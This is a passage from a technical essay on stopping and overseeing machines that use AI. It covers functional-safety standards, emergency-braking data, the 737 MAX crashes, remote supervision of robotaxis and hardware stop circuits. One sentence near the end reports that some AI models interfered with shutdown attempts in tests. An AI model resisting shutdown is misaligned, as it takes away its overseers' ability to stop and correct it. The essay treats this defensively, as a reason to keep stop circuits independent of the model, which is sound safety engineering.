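Using AI to provide protection is more contentious than protecting an AI system, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that some safety standards explicitly forbid it. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above. These levels run from 1 to 4, and at level 2 a function that acts on demand may fail at most about once in 100 demands. One objection is that AI can make software less predictable and harder to verify. Related standards for trains, machinery and process plants are just as strict, while ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, doesn't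 mention AI and so doesn't forbid it.

TR 5469 is more open to AI in safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. However, it gives only guidance, with no requirements that a manufacturer could certify against. It also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which undermines the evidence that it is safe.

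*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the report's scheme for sorting uses of AI by technology and by role. Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully with existing methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The six usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where the AI is separate from the safety function and can't affect it. At level D, existing risk reduction methods are enough.

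Flehmig and colleagues chose level D for a system that helps staff refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will collect, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammable limit, whatever the AI has forecast. The solvent tank has the same arrangement, with AI helping the operator avoid a costly shutdown. The authors tested the forecasts on data from an experimental channel because they knew of no open data from a ship. In their design, the AI and the shutdown can share hydrogen sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading even though their software is separate.

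TR 5469 suggests three structures for AI that does more than advise: a non-AI backup to switch to, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within limits, and a voting component that combines the outputs of several models. Designers can use these structures together. The first two closely resemble Simplex switching and shielding. Voting is weaker protection if all the models learned from the same data, because they may make the same mistake.

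A successor to TR 5469 that sets requirements, TS 22440, is being developed. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing general standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industry to adopt such AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, lists the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. For now, an AI system is easiest to justify if its safety function contains no AI.

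### Automatic emergency braking

When a safety system shuts a valve against an operator's wishes, the usual result is lost production. In a car or an aircraft, protection that overrules the driver or pilot could itself cause a crash, so its benefits need to be measurable.

Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision and brakes if the driver hasn't. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that vehicles with the system ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury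 Crashes* (2025), found that the reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

The benefit for people outside cars is much smaller. The version that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious injuries was 10%, but there were too few such crashes for this estimate to be reliable.

PARTS also found that vehicles that only warned the driver about drifting out of lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road, while those that could also steer back had 5.3% fewer. The effect is small, but it suggests that some drivers don't respond to a warning in time, or at all.

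PARTS knew which vehicles left the factory with automatic braking, but not whether it was switched on at the time of a crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit of a working system would be larger than 49%. All of these vehicles also had a collision warning, so the figure combines the effects of warning and braking. It counts vehicles that struck the one in front, so it doesn't account for crashes in which a car braked for nothing and was hit from behind. Even so, the benefit of halving rear-end collisions would outweigh the harm from quite a few false alarms.

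Automatic emergency braking can override the driver, but only for a second or two, and in many cars the driver can cancel it by steering away or pressing the accelerator hard. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out the US rule that will require it on all new light vehicles. Under the rule, drivers won't be able to turn the system off, except in limited law-enforcement cases, according to the car-parts trade association's SEMA News. The rule sets performance tests but doesn't prescribe sensors, so a maker may rely on a single camera. The tests include driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars to check for false alarms. The rule also requires the system to warn the driver when it malfunctions.

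In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for carmakers to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The rule requires much more than most cars in the PARTS data had to achieve, including braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles per hour. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the Transportation Department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

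### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-known case of automation wrongly overruling people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The function responsible, MCAS, followed fixed rules that any engineer at Boeing could have read, and was not AI.

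Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one vane at a time. If that vane's reading was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

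Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that the active vane on the Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew did this on the same aircraft with the same fault and reached Jakarta safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. Flight data indicate that they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A human fallback also has a recoverable region, and the crew had left it,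 as the tank in the earlier example does past 280 cm. They had no monitor to warn them before that happened.

MCAS differed from automatic braking mainly in how much authority it had. Each stabiliser movement was limited, but the number of movements was not, so the total could exceed what the pilots could counter by pulling back on the column. Pulling back interrupted automatic nose-down stabiliser movements on earlier 737s, but it did not interrupt MCAS on the MAX. A driver can usually carry on after a car brakes for a shadow, but each repetition of MCAS left the pilots worse off unless they fully reversed it.

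This also explains why relying on one sensor was so much more dangerous in the aircraft. It already had a second vane, and comparing the two would have exposed the fault within seconds. An alert for disagreement between them existed, but it didn't work on most of the fleet because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that a crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. A LOPA analyst would have refused to credit the crew's response, because Boeing had evidence that it could be too slow and had not given airline pilots the chance to practise it. Disclosure alone might not have been enough,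 because the Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had warned airlines about the fault.

The US aviation regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made three changes. MCAS now compares both vanes and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it by pulling back. Pilots also train for its failure. The redesign keeps the automatic function but turns it off when its inputs are doubtful, which is safe because two trained pilots are at the controls. A driverless taxi whose sensors disagree has nobody on board to take over, so it has to stop by itself or get help from elsewhere.

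## The case for supervision from a distance

Companies that run driverless taxis, and makers of machinery such as driverless quarry trucks, generally accept that a vehicle with no driver has to reach a safe state by itself. They would give most of the remaining human authority to trained remote staff, who can advise the machine, stop it or send somebody out to it. People at the machine could still make a few simple requests, such as asking the car to pull over.

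In this view, automatic protection handles anything that happens within a second or two, while remote staff deal with slower problems, such as a blocked lane, a passenger who feels ill, or a software version that has started to malfunction.

### Why the companies want the authority elsewhere

One reason to supervise from a distance is that the passenger may be drunk, asleep or a teenager. The US brake standard requires a foot pedal, and NHTSA has proposed changing it for vehicles without manual driving controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* that a passenger who could reach a pedal might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving.

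That is a good argument against a pedal, but a weaker one against a stop button, because a designer can decide what the button does. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), a set of recommendations for driverless ride-hailing fleets, presumes that any use outside an emergency is misuse, which companies should discourage by design or policy. The main risk it describes is that a car that stops quickly might stop in the middle of fast traffic. It still keeps the button, and recommends how the car should respond to a stop request.

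The other reason is that a fleet company can see a pattern that no single passenger can. Suppose that a software update introduces a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving. One car running day and night would take more than a year, on average, to show it. With N cars on the road and a fault rate of λ per car per hour, the average wait for the next event is

1 / (Nλ)

hours, which for 2,000 cars is five. A company that halts the version after the third event has exposed the public for about 15 hours. The three passengers involved would each have seen one odd manoeuvre, with no way of telling a bad version from a bad moment, and the stop button in each car would have stopped only that car.

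These figures are invented, and they assume that the company recognises the events and is willing to act on them. A case in Austin, Texas, gives some reason to doubt this. In autumn 2025 the city's school district reported that driverless taxis from Waymo, the largest US fleet company, had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, but recalled the software in December. It could have halted every car at once, but some of the evidence came from outside the company, and the district had no power to order a halt.

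### Monitoring, assistance, driving and stopping

"Remote supervision" covers several arrangements with very different network requirements. A UK paper of October 2026 for the UN's vehicle-regulation forum sorts them into fleet management, assistance, driving and termination. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, has summarised the paper.

Fleet management is mostly monitoring. Staff track the vehicles' locations and watch for failures, while the vehicles do all the driving. If the link to a vehicle drops, staff can no longer monitor it, but it still has everything it needs to steer and brake.

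In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself but gets advice from a person. A taxi that reaches a half-closed street might send camera images to an assistant with a question about which lane is open. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car follows the suggestion only if its own sensors show that the way is clear. The link has to carry images to the assistant and an answer back, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm if the car is already stopped somewhere safe. If no answer comes, the car may stay where it is. A small number of people can therefore support many cars. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

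Remote assistants' mistakes can be dangerous even though, as companies often stress, assistants do not drive. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The assistant's error was decisive, although the car did all the steering and braking.

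Remote driving requires a much faster and more reliable connection than remote supervision. A distant person steers and brakes the vehicle, so video has to arrive continuously and with little delay. The vehicle also needs an automatic way to stop if the video freezes.

Governments have been wary of remote operation. DGITM (2024), from a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, under which a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. France also separates the person who carries out a remote intervention from a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures. In Australia, the National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (automated driving system) lists the risks remote operation adds: lost connections, cyberattacks, intruders, disruption at the control centre and the limits of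 the staff. Its 2024 proposals would require remote driving to be done from within Australia and hold the company responsible for the automated system accountable for its safety.

A remote stop needs the least from the network, because one short message can be enough. In the UK paper's scheme, remote termination disables the automated driving until somebody withdraws the order. The vehicle still has to bring itself to rest after it receives the message. Remote termination is the way to halt a faulty version everywhere, provided the message gets through.

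### What a passenger or a firefighter can do

WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies developing driverless vehicles. The consortium recommends that every fleet-managed vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call feature, or both. The emergency stop lets a passenger who perceives an emergency command a controlled stop. On this wording, a car with only a call button would appear to comply, even though its passenger would have no direct way to stop it.

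Waymo gives its passengers more than that. They can press a "pull over" button on the car's screen or in the phone app, and the car looks for a suitable place to stop. A support button connects them to an employee. Once the car has stopped, they can let themselves out with the door handle. Only the door handle, like the packing robot's red button, depends on neither the driving software nor the company.

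Sending stop requests through trained staff or cautious software reduces needless stops, but it also prevents some justified ones, because a frightened passenger may be unable to explain the problem or may be cut off. How many it prevents depends largely on how fast the staff answer and how readily they believe the caller.

A police officer or firefighter may need a driverless car out of the way, or need to be sure that it won't move while they work beside it. Waymo runs a telephone line for emergency services and publishes instructions for them. Its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so once the automated driving is off, a firefighter can get in and drive the car clear of a hose. Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses taxis without a steering wheel or pedals. If one won't move itself, even with remote help, the crew has to have it towed or work around it.

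### California's rules

Driverless taxis have obstructed emergency crews in California more than in most places. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required companies whose cars run without a human driver to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official speak to a remote human operator.

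Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area on a map. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so the message is more useful for a large fire that will burn all night than for a hose that a crew has just laid across the street. Geofencing is probably the best example of what remote control does better than local control, because a button in a single car could not clear a district.

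The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits, revised its regulations in 2026. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, keep their plans for dealing with emergency crews up to date, and give those crews access to a manual override. The regulations distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants and set training and qualification requirements for both. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have no driver to ticket, but they can now issue a notice to the company.

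Most of these duties make it easier for an official to reach a remote person, but the official still depends on that person to act. The manual override is the exception, if the company builds it to work without a signal from its servers. The 30-second limit covers only how quickly somebody must answer, and a car can still be blocking a fire station's exit long after that.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Because the forum works under two treaties with different members, it adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, whose technical requirements are largely the same. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026),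 Japan's representative told the forum that the regulations rely more on the maker's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. A maker therefore has considerable freedom in how much remote help to use, as long as it can defend the choice.

Neither text had much direct legal force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. It will not bind members that object or opt out. Regulation No. 26 already exists, but it takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text,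 and to give the forum written reasons if it cannot.

The US belongs only to the second treaty. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China told the forum that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions of its own. Canada should update its standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

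#### Who can switch the system off

The UN rules divide automated driving features into those that need a fallback user, a person on board who must be ready to take over, and those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that when a feature needs a fallback user, the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and must stop the vehicle if nobody responds.

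A driverless taxi uses a feature that needs no fallback user. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, have proposed an amendment to the rules on requests to switch off such a feature. The system would begin handing over control only if it could assess that the person was available to drive. They say the current wording could be misread as requiring the system to begin whenever a user asks. In their view, the user of a driverless car has no unconditional right to switch off the automation.

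It seems sensible for a car to refuse to hand its steering to somebody in the back seat, but that is no reason to refuse a request to stop, which a passenger can make without being able to drive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles, treats the two requests separately. As adopted, it requires that occupants be able to request a manoeuvre that stops the vehicle, though the automated system still determines how to carry it out.

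#### Remote help and lost contact

The UN text is much vaguer about remote staff. It refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which summarises a request for clearer terms. The terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" also caused confusion, but the drafters intended no difference between them, according to proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Both mean that the system needs support with a tactical decision, such as whether to pass an obstruction, while still doing all the driving.

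Because the vehicle steers and brakes itself throughout, a lost link should not leave it without a driver. But it may not get the remote help it needs, and stalled taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan have shown how disruptive that can be. The UK paper suggests that the forum consider new requirements for how a system behaves when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Connectivity and remote assistance are both on the agenda for a second phase of work, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Draft amendments are due by January 2029, so until then makers may have to decide for themselves how their systems should respond.

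#### Where the vehicle comes to rest

The UN texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition" rather than a minimal one, which is arguably more accurate, since a stationary car can still be in danger. A second UK paper lists events that can put a vehicle in this state, including a collision, a fault, a remote termination, a fallback user's failure to take over, and departure from the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as dry weather or a mapped city.

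The rules set out when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or exactly where. Under text proposed for the same *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposed clarifying that a system of either kind must aim for a safe location after leaving its design conditions and obey traffic rules on the way.

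A stop in a live lane can therefore comply if the vehicle has no better option. But another vehicle may then hit the car, even though it stopped as designed. The drafters discussed whether to treat a poor choice of stopping place as a system failure, and deferred the question of collisions to the next phase. This matters a great deal for remote supervision, because a company that orders a thousand cars to stop does not choose where each one stops.

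Under GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation*, an automated system needs a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other officials who direct traffic, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". The maker may meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the official drive. The forum expects to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

### Remote authority and local protection in mobile machinery

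The European Union's Machinery Regulation is stricter about remote supervision than the UN vehicle rules. Its rules for autonomous mobile machinery apply to driverless forklifts and quarry trucks, for example, but not to farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law.

Section 3.2.4 provides, where relevant, for a "supervisory function" through which the machine must give a distant supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and where it is, and an alert when something dangerous is happening or about to happen. The supervisor has three powers, to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and can use them only while the machine's movements and working area are visible, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

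Section 3.3 also requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order. Under section 3.3.3, the machine must also work inside an enclosed, guarded zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both.

Take a driverless forklift that has stopped beside a fallen box. A supervisor in another city looks at the camera picture and orders it to a parking bay. As it sets off, a worker steps behind it, outside the camera's view. The forklift's own scanner detects the worker and stops the truck, and the supervisor's order makes no difference. If the network fails a minute later, the supervisory function is no longer active, and the truck has to stop for that reason instead. In logical terms, the machine may move only if

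supervision is active AND local protection permits it

so either side can halt the truck, and neither can make it move against the other. A mistaken supervisor can cost the warehouse some time but should not be able to drive the forklift into somebody, at least while the scanner works. This is close to the runtime assurance described earlier, with the remote human in the position of the AI.

The drawback is that every interruption on either side stops work. If the link is down for 1 per cent of the time, the forklift is idle for at least that long, and one network fault can halt every forklift in the building. A warehouse can usually tolerate this because a stationary forklift is safe almost anywhere. A taxi under the same rule would brake if it lost its signal in a tunnel, which helps to explain why the UN rules let a car drive on without its supervisors.

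The supervisory function does not protect the worker who stepped behind the truck. That worker relies on the scanner and, if it misses them, on the red stop button that manufacturers commonly fit to the truck.

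## Does the stop work when the software has failed?

A stop button matters most when the software driving the machine has crashed, frozen or begun to do something nobody intended. A stop signal that passed through that software could fail with it, so designers give the signal a separate route to the motors. The protection this gives depends on what that route shares with the software's own route, and on whether people leave the separate route intact once the machine is in use.

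### From the button to the motor

Suppose a robot arm inside a fenced cell lifts metal castings out of a bin. A neural network picks a place to grip from camera images, the robot's ordinary controller turns that choice into joint movements, and an electronic drive feeds current to each motor. The stop button is on a post beside the gate.

The latching button has two contacts, each in its own 24-volt circuit, or channel. The robot can run only while current flows in both channels, so a cut wire or a dead power supply stops it just as the button does. A fault that keeps a channel live, such as a contact that sticks closed, is more dangerous. The other channel can still stop the robot, unless the two channels' wires are touching, in which case the stuck contact keeps both live. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, a manual page from an American maker of motion-control equipment, calls this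 short circuit the primary concern in the wiring and tells installers to test each channel separately.

Both channels run to a safety relay, a small unit with one fixed job, or to a safety PLC, a programmable controller with built-in self-checks. Either device compares the channels. If only one channel opens, the device still stops the robot, and it should then block a restart until somebody has repaired the fault. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a typical circuit in which the safety unit releases two further relays, either of which can stop the motor. Each of these relays has an extra contact linked mechanically to its main ones, so the safety unit can check that the main contacts have opened.

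The last step is called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by using a rapid pattern of pulses to switch transistors on and off, and without that pattern the motor can't produce torque. *Safety concept*, from the German manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes a drive whose safety circuit blocks the pulses, and locks them out permanently if its diagnostics find a fault. In Aerotech's drive, one channel disconnects the transistors on the high side of the power stage and the other those on the low side. Disconnecting either set stops the drive from producing motion, whatever the robot's software commands.

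Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that removing torque lets the drive coast to a stop rather than braking it, and that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. Without a mechanical brake, an arm holding a heavy casting could sag or fall.

Aerotech's drive waits 450 to 550 milliseconds before it removes torque, which gives its ordinary software time to slow the motor smoothly. But that software has no safety rating, and Aerotech tells designers to leave the smooth stop out of their safety calculations. If the software has failed, a part moving at one metre per second could travel 55 centimetres under power before it begins to coast. An engineer who measured the stopping distance while the software was working would therefore put the fence too close.

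The ordinary controller can also have its own way of stopping the robot. In another circuit that Hauke and colleagues describe, switches on the guards send signals to a safety unit, while an ordinary PLC reads a second set of contacts and can cut the motor's power through a separate relay. Either one can stop the machine without the other. An AI that detects something odd could add protection by stopping the machine through the PLC, and the safety unit would still work if the AI failed.

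If the cell uses a safety PLC, the stop passes through software, but not the software that runs the robot. Programmers usually build this safety software by connecting ready-made, validated blocks in a restricted language. The current machine-control standard allows a shortened development process for such work, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from DGUV, the German accident insurers' federation. A programmer can still connect the blocks wrongly, so somebody has to press every button on the finished machine and check what stops.

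### Why releasing the button must not restart the robot

Releasing the button only resets the stop and, under ISO 13850, must not restart the robot. The person at the button may not be able to see the whole cell, and a colleague may have gone in to free a casting. The AI's last plan is also out of date, because somebody has disturbed the bin since the plan was made. Requiring a separate start command gives someone time to check the cell and anyone inside time to shout.

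*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The cleared sensor signal was enough to restart the robot, which struck the worker.

According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the machine-control standard also requires a manual reset to respond to a change in the signal, to guard against foreseeable misuse. If a steady signal were enough, someone could tape the reset button down and the stop would reset itself every time.

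ISO does not count an emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up, even if it resets correctly, because anyone passing can release the button. A fitter working inside the cell needs to isolate the power and padlock the isolator.

### A stop on a screen or in a message

A touchscreen stop works only if the panel registers the tap, its operating system and display program process it, the network carries it, and the controller is still running its program. If any of these freezes, the image of a red button may stay on the screen but do nothing. A touchscreen is reasonable for the normal stop at the end of a shift, when someone can try again or walk to the post.

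A stop sent to the AI as a message depends on even more, because the model has to process the message and act on it. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A circuit that removes torque doesn't depend on what the model does, because the model is not part of the circuit. The transistors need the two safety signals as well as the drive's commands, and the model can influence only the commands, as long as it has no access to the safety PLC's program or settings.

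The robot is unusually easy to stop because the current that moves its arm has to pass through a few transistors in one cabinet, however many servers help to plan the movement. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so pulling a single plug would not stop them.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

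ISO 13849-1, the machine-control standard, rates a complete safety function, from the button to the motor, by how often it is likely to fail dangerously. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the machine unable to stop on command. The ratings are called performance levels and run from a to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, and Hauke and colleagues show how the two scales correspond:

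| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one every | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

Designers choose the required level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, how often and how long people are in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. They then have to show that their circuit reaches it. For the button circuit described above, Hauke and colleagues required level d and calculated 0.000000088 dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 1,300 years, which is level e. The button accounts for about half of that rate and the pair of relays for nearly all the rest. The safety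 unit contributes less than 3 per cent, so the weak points are mechanical parts that wear or stick. The calculation assumes that somebody presses each button at least once a year.

Failures per hour are not a helpful measure for a function that people use less than once a year, because the function only has to work when somebody needs it. ISO 13849-1 leaves such functions to the IEC 61508 series, which rates them by their average probability of failure on demand. Many emergency-stop buttons probably belong in this group, unless somebody presses them as a test.

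The two standards differ on AI. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on Part 1 of that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

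The draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers AI software in class I of the TR 5469 scheme, and class II software together with the extra requirements of the unfinished TS 22440. For class III, which existing methods can't handle, it applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A company would therefore have trouble rating a neural network that decides whether the robot stops, though it can already rate a stop built from a button and two relays.

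### How much a second channel helps

A second channel improves a stop circuit by less than one might expect. Take a single channel with a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.000001 per hour, counting only faults that nobody notices until the next test, and a test interval T of one year, or 8,760 hours. These are example values. The chance that the channel has failed by time t is about λt, which grows from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one. Its average over the year is

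λT / 2 = 0.0044

so the stop fails about once in 230 demands.

If a second channel is identical but completely independent, the stop fails only when both channels have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is

(λT)² / 3 = 0.000026

or once in about 39,000 demands, roughly 170 times better.

Real channels are never completely independent. One voltage surge can weld both contacts, and one leak of coolant can flood both terminals. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and write β for the share of dangerous failures that disable both channels at once. With β at 10 per cent, the average becomes

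((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 = 0.000021 + 0.000438 = 0.00046

or about once in 2,200 demands. The second channel has made the stop about ten times more reliable, not 170 times, and common causes account for 95 per cent of the failures that remain.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 0.00044, while reducing β to 2 per cent would lower it to 0.00011. Once there are two channels, money is better spent on keeping them apart than on adding more. ISO 13849-1 encourages this with a points system for measures against common causes, under which any two-channel design needs at least 65 points out of 100. The circuit from Hauke and colleagues scores 70, including 15 for separating the channels, 15 for protection against overvoltage and similar threats, and 35 for resistance to environmental conditions.

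Frequent testing can reduce the risk of failure as much as adding a second channel. A single channel tested monthly has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.00037, slightly lower than that of two channels tested yearly, as long as the test finds every fault and doesn't damage anything.

These formulas cover parts that fail at random. A programming mistake is present from the start, and if both channels run the same program, both contain it. Testing the button each year won't reveal the mistake if it only has an effect under conditions the test doesn't reproduce.

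### Disconnecting the AI from a PLC

When an AI tunes a process that has to keep running, a route back to fixed logic or manual control does the job of the separate circuit. For example, suppose the tank pump runs at speed u = K(y − r), where y is the water level, r is the target level and K is 2 per cent of full speed per centimetre. An AI rewrites r to save electricity, and the engineers' own fixed value for r is 150 cm. These numbers are also invented.

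The simplest protection is a limit on the targets the PLC will use. If the range is 130 to 180 cm and the AI sends 900, the PLC uses 180. The engineers have to check that the tank is safe at both ends of the range during the heaviest inflow, because a faulty AI could hold the target at either end for days. The limits also need to be in a part of the PLC's program that the AI's login can't change.

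A timer, usually called a watchdog, detects a lost signal. The AI's computer adds one to a counter every second, and the PLC restarts a ten-second timer whenever the count changes. If the timer runs out, the PLC returns to 150 cm and sounds an alarm. The counter should come from the same program that calculates the target. Otherwise a working network card could keep counting after the model has hung, and the PLC would go on using a stale target. A watchdog can't detect bad targets from an AI that is running normally.

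A person needs a switch to take over when the software has failed. A selector on the panel might have positions for AI, fixed and manual. In the fixed position, the PLC no longer reads the AI's target. The manual position should bypass the PLC and connect the pump's starter to buttons on the panel, because the PLC itself may have failed. A technician can test most of this in a few minutes by unplugging the AI's network cable and turning the switch.

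The change itself can do damage if it is abrupt. Suppose the AI has set the target to 180 cm and the water is at 190 cm, so the pump runs at 20 per cent. Returning the target to 150 cm at once would raise the speed to 80 per cent, and the surge could burst a pipe joint. If the PLC instead lowers the target by one centimetre per second, the pump speeds up over half a minute. Engineers call this gradual change a bumpless transfer.

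If the AI sets the pump speed directly, the PLC can keep a running note of b, the difference between the AI's command and its own calculation. At the moment of transfer it uses

u = K(y − r) + b

which equals the AI's last command, and then reduces b gradually to zero.

However, a bumpless transfer keeps the AI's last command partly in force for a while. That is harmless if the AI has only stopped sending commands, but if its last command was to stop the pump while the tank was filling, half a minute may be too long. The high-level float switch therefore has to bypass the gradual transfer and act immediately. A runtime-assurance monitor could turn the selector automatically, but it would need the same limits and smooth transfer.

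### How stops and safeguards fail in practice

In most of the best-documented failures, somebody had left out, bypassed or reprogrammed the protection. Cases where a sound, separate protective circuit failed because the control software crashed are harder to find.

#### Shared software

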